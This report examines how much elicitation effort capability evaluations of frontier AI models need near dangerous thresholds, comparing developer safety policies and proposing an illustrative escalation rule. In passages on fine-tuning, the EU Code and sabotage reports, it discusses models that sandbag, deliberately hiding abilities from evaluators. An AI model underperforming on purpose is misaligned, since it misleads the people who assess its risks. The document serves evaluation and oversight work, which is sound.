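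Two features of the default setup for the Erdős problems had not improved accuracy over a basic agent in an earlier benchmark of open conjectures. One let the model delegate work to copies of itself, and the other let it search 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom kept both in case future models could use them better.

#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning raises a harder question because it changes the model. If a model solves more hacking tasks after training on worked examples, it may have already had the ability or may have just learned it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for separating the two, and a companion paper reports experiments. The distinction matters less for a safety threshold if an attacker could do the same training. In that case, the statement of maximum effort should include the number and kind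 of examples, alongside tokens and attempts.

A few examples can be enough, depending on the method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares two ways to recover an ability that a model suppresses, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and targeted changes to particular internal components. Each was tested with 4, 8 or 16 examples, with five trials of each. The targeted method recovered more of the ability in nearly all comparisons. On one model, Mistral-24B, it did better with 4 examples than ordinary fine-tuning did with 16. Ordinary fine-tuning also gave less consistent results, especially with few examples, so an evaluator who tried it once and saw no improvement could easily conclude wrongly that the model lacked the ability.

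### Do early gains predict later ones?

A trial committee uses conditional power to forecast whether extra patients are likely to change the trial's conclusion. An escalation rule needs a similar forecast for extra elicitation. Without one, evaluators will spend money on models with no further capability to elicit and stop too early on models that have more.

AISI's logarithmic pattern suggests a simple way to forecast the score at a larger token budget. Suppose the laboratory's model solved 40 of the 100 tasks within 5 million tokens and another 5 by 10 million. If each doubling adds 5 points, the model will reach the pass mark of 50% at 20 million. But a gain of 5 tasks in 100 has a 95% interval from about 2 to 11, so the forecast for 20 million tokens runs from 47% to 56%, which includes the pass mark. The true range is wider because the current score of 45% is also uncertain.

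This forecast has the same weakness as the promising-zone formula, which uses the interim estimate twice. If the model solves two extra tasks by luck between 5 million and 10 million tokens, its score at 10 million is 47% instead of 45%, and the apparent gain per doubling is 7 points instead of 5. The forecast for 20 million tokens is therefore 4 points higher.

It is also hard to tell when a curve has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues call remaining growth weak if the score gains less than 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is 0.3 points for the last doubling. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs each, 0.3 points is one and a half runs, so two late successes are enough to change the label from flat to rising.

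Scores must eventually grow more slowly because they cannot exceed 100%, and growth often slows well before that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examines. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes a similar flattening as models get more time to reason. But where older models level off is a poor guide to newer ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets.

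The time a skilled person needs for a task gives some indication of how many tokens a fair test requires. For 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared this time with the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt. Tasks that take a person a minute required thousands of tokens, and hour-long tasks required millions. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Failing such a task at 2.5 million tokens is almost no evidence about ability, and if every score at small token budgets is zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. Scoring partial progress helps, and AISI does this by dividing the attack into 32 steps.

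#### Predicting many attempts from a few

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the standard pass@k formula works only up to the number of runs an evaluator has made of each task. To forecast the effect of more attempts than that, the evaluator needs a model of how difficulty varies between tasks.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that the data generally cannot settle which model is right. They treated the tasks as a random sample from a larger population and showed that, with n runs per task, different patterns of difficulty can produce exactly the same counts of successes but different success rates over more than n attempts. Only more runs per task can narrow the possibilities, no matter how many tasks are added.

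They measured the problem using public results from models that had attempted each task 10,000 times. A small Llama 3 model failed about 7% of mathematics problems even with 1,000 attempts at each. An evaluator who had seen only 16 attempts at each problem could have placed that failure rate anywhere between 0.1% and 17%, even with unlimited problems of the same kind. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to between 6.6% and 6.8%.

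Very hard tasks are the main difficulty. If a model solves a task once in 500 attempts, 16 runs will almost always show no success, just as they would for a task it can never solve. A common forecasting method estimates success on such tasks by assuming that difficulty follows a smooth curve. On one set of school mathematics problems, it underestimated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85, because a single very hard problem accounted for almost all the failures. An evaluator can still use such a forecast, but should state that it depends on that assumption.

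#### Predicting one method from another

The least predictable gains come from methods that the evaluator has not tried. Under the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 54.8% to 59.3% and then to 62.7% across the three highest reasoning settings. A different harness brought the model close to 100%, whereas someone extrapolating from those three scores would have expected a ceiling somewhat above 65%.

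Experience with an earlier model did give some indication of what to try. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations had tripled its scores. The harnesses in ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra that September differed in the same two features. An evaluator with limited money could reasonably start with whatever worked best on the previous model.

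But the size of the gain may change in either direction. Newer models have made better use of large token budgets than older models did, so a forecast based on older models would underestimate the gain from a larger budget. Newer models have generally gained less from splitting a budget across separate attempts, so a forecast would overestimate that gain. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

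AISI lists how to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question. While it develops forecasting methods, it is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. An evaluator can make that check without a forecast, but only by doing at least some high-budget runs.

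## How do developers and evaluators decide how much effort to spend?

AISI is still working out how large a budget a test needs before its result is informative. For now, developers' safety policies leave most of this decision to their evaluators. None of the policies and guidelines described below sets a minimum amount of elicitation in tokens or money. Under most of them, evaluators are expected to match the effort of a realistic attacker. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have procedures for looking more closely at models that score high in a first round of tests. These procedures are the closest thing to an escalation rule in current practice.

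### The numbers Anthropic dropped

The first version of Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks, from 2023, came close to setting a fixed budget for elicitation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the early testing method included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below each threshold. If this meant 1% of the compute used in training, a model that cost $100 million to train would get $1 million worth of elicitation. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic wanted its tests to flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level.

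Anthropic did not fully follow this method. Its page recording changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses from the first year. Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, evaluators had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, but the spending target had not ensured that evaluators used these basic techniques, even though both were well known and took little effort.

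Time was another constraint. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

Version 2 of the policy dropped both numbers in October 2024. It instead required evaluators to match the efforts they expected from potential attackers and to estimate informally how much a model's scores would rise with further scaling and research. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

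Version 2 also made some testing depend on earlier results. It turned a threshold for autonomous AI into a checkpoint. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but the model would not automatically need them. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required that, before release, a model either be "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds or have stricter safeguards in place, called ASL-3 after the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. When Anthropic upgraded a model to ASL-3 safeguards, it had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stricter ones. Anthropic therefore tested the model against the next threshold up and did not have to settle whether it had crossed the first.

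Version 3, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. In version 3.4, Anthropic does not set a figure for elicitation, a margin below the thresholds or a rule for inconclusive scores. It promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case that its models are risky, but says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

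Anthropic has to explain its judgements in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its own experts draft them, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. The officer is also responsible for ensuring the policy has enough resources. An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request one.

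Anthropic has revised the thresholds too. It changed its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. It described the April change as mostly a clarification, and said in July that the research threshold had been hard to put into practice. These revisions may have improved the definitions, but they make it harder to compare how close successive models came to the thresholds.

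In November 2026, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relayed a TechCrunch report that Anthropic was considering another update to the policy. Whether version 3.4 was still in force in December is unconfirmed.

### A closer look at high scores

OpenAI tests its models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

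OpenAI's evaluators try to approximate the most that an expected attacker could get out of a model. They use its strongest settings, the best available software around it and a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or retrain it, evaluators should also try fine-tuning it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because elicitation methods keep improving after the test.

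The framework divides the evidence into automated tests and "deep dives". The automated tests have indicator thresholds, which are scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. Evaluators can then carry out deep dives, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for more deep dives if it needs more evidence to make a recommendation.

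This lets OpenAI put more effort into difficult cases, as a promising-zone trial does. But the committee can use its discretion, and the framework doesn't limit the extra work or set a permitted error rate. High scores are also more likely to attract attention than low ones. A dangerous model that evaluators elicit poorly in the automated tests could stay below the indicator thresholds and never get a closer look.

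Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025) links scores to further work more explicitly. The company runs early-warning evaluations, giving the model suitable software and other aids, and sets an alert threshold for each evaluation. A model should reach the alert threshold before it or a successor reaches the capability threshold, which the company calls a critical capability level. The gap between the two is a safety margin that has to last until the next round of testing. If models are improving faster than expected, Google DeepMind may test more often or change the alert threshold.

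When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consulting outside experts if necessary, and prepares a response plan. This is the clearest requirement for more work near a threshold in any of these documents. But the framework does not specify how much work is required or whether it must include better elicitation, so a review of existing results might be enough. It is unconfirmed whether Google DeepMind had replaced this version of the framework by December 2026.

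### Guidance from outside the developers

In its 2024 guidance, METR asks evaluators to find out whether a model fails a task because it lacks the ability or for an avoidable reason, such as refusing, misunderstanding the required format or using a broken tool. Evaluators move from the development tasks to the final test once avoidable failures are rare. METR also recommends leaving a margin for improvements that people might make to the model after the test.

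AISI tests models for the UK government but does not decide which safeguards developers must use. It checks whether a larger token budget still helps, and if it does, evaluators have another reason to continue testing.

The invented laboratory, whose model solved 45 of 100 hacking tasks, could apply either idea. Following METR, it would study the model's failures on its development tasks. If the model often failed because a tool crashed, the laboratory would repair the tool and try again. Following AISI, it would raise the token budget and see whether the model solved more tasks. Both approaches could require the same extra work if the model had solved only 15 tasks, because neither depends on the pass mark of 50.

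Companies can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to try to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, even if the model deliberately performs badly. Their elicitation must at least match what realistic attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model. They must also give evaluators enough computing power for long tests and repeat runs.

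The Code requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements in the model after the assessment, but the Code does not specify how large the margin should be. If a risk is not acceptable, or is likely to become unacceptable soon, the company must act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release, and then assess the risk again. A company with an inconclusive test result could therefore test more to reduce its uncertainty or add safeguards to cover it.

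In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the requirements of the EU Code and a California law. The framework sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The table compares the main approaches.

| Source | Amount of elicitation | Margin | When the result is close or unclear | How effort is decided |
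|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Significant effort", with no figure | None specified | Explain the judgement in a Risk Report | Open-ended |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Approximate the most an expected attacker could extract | No figure, but results count as a lower bound | The internal committee can request deep dives | Open-ended, partly dependent on scores |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Suitable software and other aids | Alert threshold below the critical level | Assess how close the model is and prepare a response | Partly dependent on scores |
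| METR, 2024 | Improve the setup until avoidable failures are rare | Allowance for later improvements | Continue while avoidable failures are common | Open-ended development, then a preset test |
| AISI | Large token budgets | Does not set developers' margins | Check whether larger budgets still help | Dependent on gains from extra tokens |
| EU Code | State of the art, at least matching realistic attackers | Required, but no size given | Add safeguards or hold back, then reassess | Open-ended |

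### Applying safeguards without a clear answer

Several developers have applied stricter safeguards because they could not show that a model was below a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. In a trial that asked people to write plans for acquiring biological weapons, those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic considered this result too close to its limit to rule out the danger.

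OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, a level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it turned on the safeguards as a precaution, including automated monitoring of conversations about biology. In August it took the same approach to its next major model, GPT-5, without first establishing whether ChatGPT agent had reached the High level.

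In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence. A model had to do well on all of OpenAI's automated cyber tests to be a plausible candidate for High, but doing well did not prove that it could carry out the attacks described in the framework. Once a model passes such tests, repeat runs can only confirm that it passes them, so evaluators need harder or more realistic tests to learn more.

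#### GPT-6 Astra

The most serious case came in August 2026, during the development of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This level covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had made the decision only the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days.

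OpenAI acted before it had a definite answer. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

The classification changed from "cannot rule out" to "reached" in 25 days. What testing OpenAI added in that time is unconfirmed, as is whether new elicitation raised Astra's scores. OpenAI may have found stronger evidence or reinterpreted the evidence it already had. The case shows that a developer can act on an uncertain result and continue investigating, but not how much the extra investigation contributed to the new classification.

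#### Anthropic's higher biological threshold

Anthropic has responded differently to uncertainty about CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It concerns whether a model could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon with catastrophic potential. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

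Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". Anthropic kept the existing biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use. It therefore did not treat its uncertainty as a reason to classify the model as CB-2, whereas OpenAI had treated uncertainty as a reason to apply its High level.

This decision is difficult partly because no single score corresponds to replacing a rare expert. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz (2026) asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* what score would have convinced the company that a model had reached CB-2. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell which scores are close enough to justify more testing.

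### When a close result led to more work

In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for a cyber capability, although the company judged that it was still below the critical level. Its response plan included testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

By November 2025, Google DeepMind was testing Gemini 3 Pro, which solved almost all of an older set of hard hacking challenges. Evaluators could no longer learn much from that set about the limits of the model's ability. They also used a newer, harder set, and the model completed none of those challenges from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

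The added work consisted of more frequent tests and harder tasks, and the classification stayed the same. The harder tasks gave evaluators a better reason to think the model was below the critical level, as long as their elicitation was good enough. A score of zero on these tasks could also mean that the model needed better tools or a larger token budget. It is unconfirmed whether the evaluators improved the tools or raised the budget because of the alert.

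#### A threshold that more elicitation could not settle

Anthropic did a different kind of extra work when a model came near its threshold for automated AI research. In March 2025, the company split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6. As with ChatGPT agent, the developer took a precaution without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

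Anthropic also asked METR to review its argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support this claim. METR had access to information Anthropic had not published, so it could test the company's reasoning without running the model again.

Version 3.4 of the policy has a single threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, largely because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Better elicitation might show whether one model can replace researchers, but it cannot directly measure how quickly a series of models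 is improving, or how much of that improvement comes from AI rather than extra staff or computing power.

Anthropic concluded in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that the threshold had not been met, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before. METR reviewed the unredacted version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

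On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on expectations for future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had included Anthropic's judgment, made with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because a company can expect faster progress before seeing it in any one model.

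Near this threshold, Anthropic sought an outside review and used forecasts, and it changed its conclusion within three months of the August report. But it has not published enough of the forecasts for outsiders to check the decision. In the filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind, how much it expects progress to speed up, or when.

#### Deadlines still limit the effort

Outside evaluators can have too little time to investigate a close case. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that METR and Epoch AI tested the model before release under severe time constraints. On an unpublished machine-learning task, the model rediscovered four of five important insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers also found the model overconfident and said it had trouble judging ideas and testing hypotheses.

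The summary treats these results as a lower bound on what the model could do. Five insights from one task are also too few to measure the model's research ability precisely. Evaluators cannot meet a policy's requirement to match a realistic attacker if they have days with a model that attackers could study for months.

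## What would a rule for adding effort near a threshold look like?

Evaluators who have only days for a test can still decide beforehand which models should get extra effort. An escalation rule specifies how much more elicitation a score near the threshold requires, and what happens if the result is still unclear afterwards. The rule described here is an illustration that takes its structure from promising-zone trials and its methods from existing practice. None of the organisations discussed so far uses it.

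The invented laboratory tightens security for any model that can solve half of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Before seeing a new model, it would write down seven steps:

1. Give every model the same minimum elicitation effort.
2. Score the model on 100 tasks.
3. Clear the model if it solves 29 or fewer, and apply the stricter safeguards if it solves 50 or more. Scores from 30 to 49 form the escalation zone.
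4. If the score is in the zone, carry out a stated package of added elicitation.
5. Stop when the package reaches its cap, even if the engineers have more ideas.
6. Score the best setup once, on 200 held-out tasks.
7. Clear the model if this score shows that it is below the threshold. Otherwise, apply the stricter safeguards.

All the numbers in this example are invented, including the limits of the zone.

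### Why every model needs a minimum effort

The later steps treat a low score as evidence of low ability, which is a mistake if a simple fault caused the low score. Suppose a model refuses 40 of the 100 tasks, a tool crashes on another 20, and the model solves half of the remaining 40, for a score of 20%. Under the assumptions explained below, a model with that score has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching the threshold, so the laboratory would clear it. If the laboratory fixed the refusals and the tool, the same model might solve half of all the tasks.

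One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows this mistake. The developer promises in-depth tests if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". This cautious trigger resembles an escalation rule, but the framework mentions prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and ways of overcoming refusals only for the in-depth tests. A model that refused most of the preliminary tasks might therefore never get the tests designed to deal with refusals.

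Evaluators already have a good idea of what a minimum should include. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to read transcripts, especially of failed runs, and look for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. If there are too many transcripts to read, evaluators can search for typical refusal phrases or have another model scan them, as long as people check a sample of its judgements. The Network, whose ten members include the UK, the US, the EU and Singapore, wrote the document mainly for automated tests of a model's answers, but considers many of the practices suitable for agents too.

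The company running the model may also be at fault. Providers can serve the same model with reduced numerical precision or a shorter context window, and evaluators can't detect this from an average score. The Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds a pilot study, fixes for glaring failures and a thorough trial of known prompting techniques. The laboratory could also run the previous model on the same tasks. If the new model did worse overall, the setup would be a likely cause. Doing worse on individual tasks would be less surprising, since AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

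Even a working setup can miss an ability if the model gets stuck before it can use that ability. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network that controls industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and could not complete the attack, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An evaluator could start some runs past such an obstacle to test the later stages separately.

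### Setting the escalation zone

To set the zone, the laboratory needs to estimate how much its added elicitation will raise a model's score. In this example it expects a gain of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 4. If a model has solved s of the first 100 tasks, the chance that its success rate after added elicitation will be at least 50% is roughly

Φ[(s + 8 − 50) / √(s(100 − s)/100 + 4²)]

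The numerator is the expected distance from the threshold in percentage points. The denominator combines the chance error in the first score with the uncertainty about the gain.

If the new model solves 42 tasks, its expected success rate after added elicitation is 50%, exactly at the threshold, so the model has about a 50% chance of reaching it. The chance error in the first score is about 4.9 points, which combines with the 4-point uncertainty in the gain to give a total uncertainty of about 6.4 points.

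| Tasks solved out of 100 | Expected rate after added elicitation | Chance of reaching 50% | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33% | 0.2% | Clear |
| 29 | 37% | 1.6% | Clear |
| 30 | 38% | 2.4% | Escalate |
| 35 | 43% | 13% | Escalate |
| 42 | 50% | 50% | Escalate |
| 45 | 53% | 68% | Escalate |
| 49 | 57% | 86% | Escalate |
| 50 | 58% | 89% | Apply safeguards |

The laboratory escalates whenever this chance is above 2%, so the zone starts at 30 solved tasks. It ends at 49 because a model that solves 50 has already reached the pass mark, and better elicitation is unlikely to lower its score.

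The 2% limit is a judgement about how much risk to accept, but the exact figure has little effect on where the zone starts. The zone would start at 29 with a 1% limit and at 32 with a 5% limit.

#### Why conditional power gives the wrong zone

A trial committee would set the zone by conditional power, the trial's chance of success. Here, success means concluding that the model has crossed the threshold. With 200 held-out tasks, the laboratory could conclude this with 95% confidence only if the model solved at least 112.

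A model that solved 42 of the first 100 tasks is expected to solve 50% after added elicitation. If 50% were its true rate, it would have only about a 5% chance of solving 112 or more held-out tasks. This conditional power is far below the schizophrenia trial's lower limit of 36.5%, so a committee following that trial's rule would add no effort, even though the model has an even chance of being dangerous.

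If the laboratory copied the trial's limits of 36.5% and 80%, its zone would cover only models that solved 47 to 49 tasks, which it would already be unwilling to clear on the first score alone. It would do no extra work on the models it would clear on that score, those that solved 41 tasks or fewer, so the copied zone would prevent no missed crossings.

The two rules differ because sponsors and evaluators are trying to avoid different losses. A sponsor does not want to pay for patients in a trial that will probably fail. An evaluator should be willing to spend more when there is even a small chance that the model has crossed the threshold, because the alternative is to clear the model.

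The laboratory can still borrow one idea from Hsiao and colleagues, who use an effect size chosen before the trial instead of the interim estimate. It can use earlier models to estimate the gain from extra elicitation, instead of relying on the new model's own first improvements.

#### How large a gain to expect

The zone depends much more on the estimated gain than on the 2% limit. If the laboratory expected a gain of 20 points with a standard deviation of 10, the zone would run from 9 to 49. Almost every model with any success would then need the full package, so the rule would differ little from maximum elicitation for every model.

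Gains of that size are possible when the first setup is poor. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 33% on a set of software repairs with a simple scaffold (another word for harness). The same model reached 62.2% with the best public scaffold. The best scaffolds often had knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests. A laboratory that expected a gain of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 4, would have considered a 29-point gain practically impossible.

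A thorough minimum effort makes large gains from further effort less likely because it already includes the easy improvements. AISI found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues started from the larger budgets usual in published tests and gained about 1 point or less. The laboratory should therefore estimate the gain from models that had received the same minimum effort.

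The laboratory also needs to keep checking its estimate of the gains from added elicitation, since newer models have made better use of large token budgets than older ones. Models that score below 30 never receive the added elicitation, so the laboratory would not find out if it had underestimated their gains. It could check by giving the full package to a few of them, chosen at random.

### The package, the cap and the held-out tasks

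For a model in the zone, the package might consist of the following:

- a token limit of 50 million per task instead of 5 million
- the harness that worked best on the previous model
- fine-tuning on 16 worked examples
- two weeks of work by two engineers on prompts and tools

The laboratory lists methods as well as a budget, because a better harness can raise a score while reducing the cost. If AISI's average of about $10 per attempt at 50 million tokens applied here, a single run of 200 held-out tasks would cost about $2,000. Most of the expense would probably be the engineers' time.

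The package must also specify how many attempts the model gets at each task. If the threshold refers to success in a single attempt, the laboratory cannot switch to the best of ten attempts halfway through.

The cap limits the developer's costs, but it also limits what the test can show, because "fully elicited capability" then means capability elicited with at most that much effort. The developer should therefore base the cap on the effort realistic attackers could make, and allow a margin if it cannot afford to match them.

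The package could vary across the zone. Adding smaller amounts of effort over a wider range of results can be more efficient, as Jennison and Turnbull found with patients. For example, the laboratory could try only a larger token budget on models that scored between 20 and 29.

#### Dividing up the tasks

The final score has to come from held-out tasks to avoid the winner's curse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests dividing tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on 2 to 5 tasks, improve their methods on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and report a final score from the remaining 20% to 30%.

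At those proportions, a final test of 200 tasks would require about 670 to 1,000 tasks in total. Few laboratories will have that many difficult hacking tasks. The Network treats its percentages as a starting point and says the number of tasks in the sets used for exploring and improving methods usually matters more than their share of the total. The invented laboratory could improve its methods on the 100 tasks from the first score, which it no longer needs to keep unseen, and save the other 200 for the final test. Its engineers would then have fewer tasks to work with, so they might settle on a weaker method.

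The laboratory could use Pilditch's stopping software to save runs while comparing methods on the first 100 tasks. It should be more careful about using the software's intervals in the final test, because someone deciding whether to clear a dangerous model needs the stated confidence to be accurate. In simulations where tasks varied moderately in difficulty, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

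The laboratory should record all of these choices before it starts. The International Network considers it best practice for evaluators to agree on their experiments, and even review a draft report, before they begin work on the model. They should also record the settings they tried and discarded. An outside reviewer could then check whether the engineers used the whole package or stopped after the first method that left the score below the pass mark.

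### The final test and an unclear result

The model that solved 42 of the first 100 tasks is in the escalation zone, so the laboratory carries out the package and runs the final test. The model solves 96 of the 200 held-out tasks, or 48%. The standard error is about 3.5 points, and the upper 95% bound is

48 + 1.645 × 3.53 = 53.8%

The laboratory clears a model only if this bound is below 50%, which means solving 88 tasks or fewer. This model is not cleared, even though its score is below the pass mark. The laboratory also has not shown that the model has crossed the threshold, because the lower 95% bound is about 42%.

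In the last step of the rule, the laboratory applies the stricter safeguards and reports the result as unresolved. Anthropic and OpenAI have already made similar decisions when they could not rule out a dangerous capability, but under this rule the laboratory commits to the decision before it knows the score. Otherwise, a team that wanted to release the model could argue that 48% was close enough to a pass, or ask for another round of testing in the hope of a lower score.

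This default decision would settle many of the difficult cases, because a final test of 200 tasks is too small to separate models close to the threshold. Among models that reach the final test with a true success rate of 52%, about 84% would get an unresolved result. The laboratory would conclude that about 14% had crossed the threshold, and it would wrongly clear about 1%. At a true rate of 45%, about 58% would be unresolved and the laboratory would clear the other 42%.

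### How the rule compares with a preset budget

A laboratory with a preset budget would give each model the minimum effort, run the first 100 tasks and stop. For a fair comparison, it would use the same standard as the final test and clear a model only if the upper 95% bound on its score is below 50%. It would therefore clear models that solve 41 tasks or fewer.

Suppose a model can solve 52% of tasks when fully elicited but only 44% with the minimum effort. At minimum effort, it will solve 41 or fewer of the first 100 tasks about 31% of the time, so the preset budget misses nearly a third of such threshold crossings.

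The escalation rule could miss this model in two ways. The model could score below 30 at the start, which happens about 0.2% of the time. Or it could land in the zone, receive the added elicitation, reach its true rate of 52% and still solve 88 or fewer of the 200 held-out tasks. That whole sequence happens about 1.2% of the time. The total chance of a missed crossing falls from about 31% to about 1%.

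The escalation rule makes false alarms much more common. A model that can solve 45% of tasks when fully elicited would solve about 37% after the minimum effort. With a preset budget, the laboratory would fail to clear this model about 18% of the time. Under the escalation rule, the model enters the zone about 94% of the time, and with the added elicitation it solves 45% of tasks on average. In about 58% of those cases, its final score is too high for the laboratory to clear it. Including the rare cases in which it solves 50 or more of the first 100 tasks, the false-alarm rate rises to about 55%.

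The preset budget has a lower false-alarm rate because it underestimates what the model can do. It measures the model at 37%, far enough below the 50% threshold to clear it easily. The model's true capability is 45%, and a 200-task test often cannot show that this is below 50%. The laboratory could correct much of this by enlarging the final test to about 620 held-out tasks. The false-alarm rate would then fall from 55% to about 19%, close to that of the preset budget, and missed crossings would become even rarer.

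#### If the gain is only 2 points

The benefit depends on the added elicitation working as well as the laboratory expects. A gain of only 2 points could mean either that it failed to bring out most of the model's remaining ability or that the model had little left.

| Gain from added elicitation | Missed crossings at 52%: preset | Missed crossings at 52%: escalation | False alarms at 45%: preset | False alarms at 45%: escalation |
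|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points available, all 8 gained | 31% | 1% | 18% | 55% |
| 8 points available, only 2 gained | 31% | 27% | 18% | 7% |
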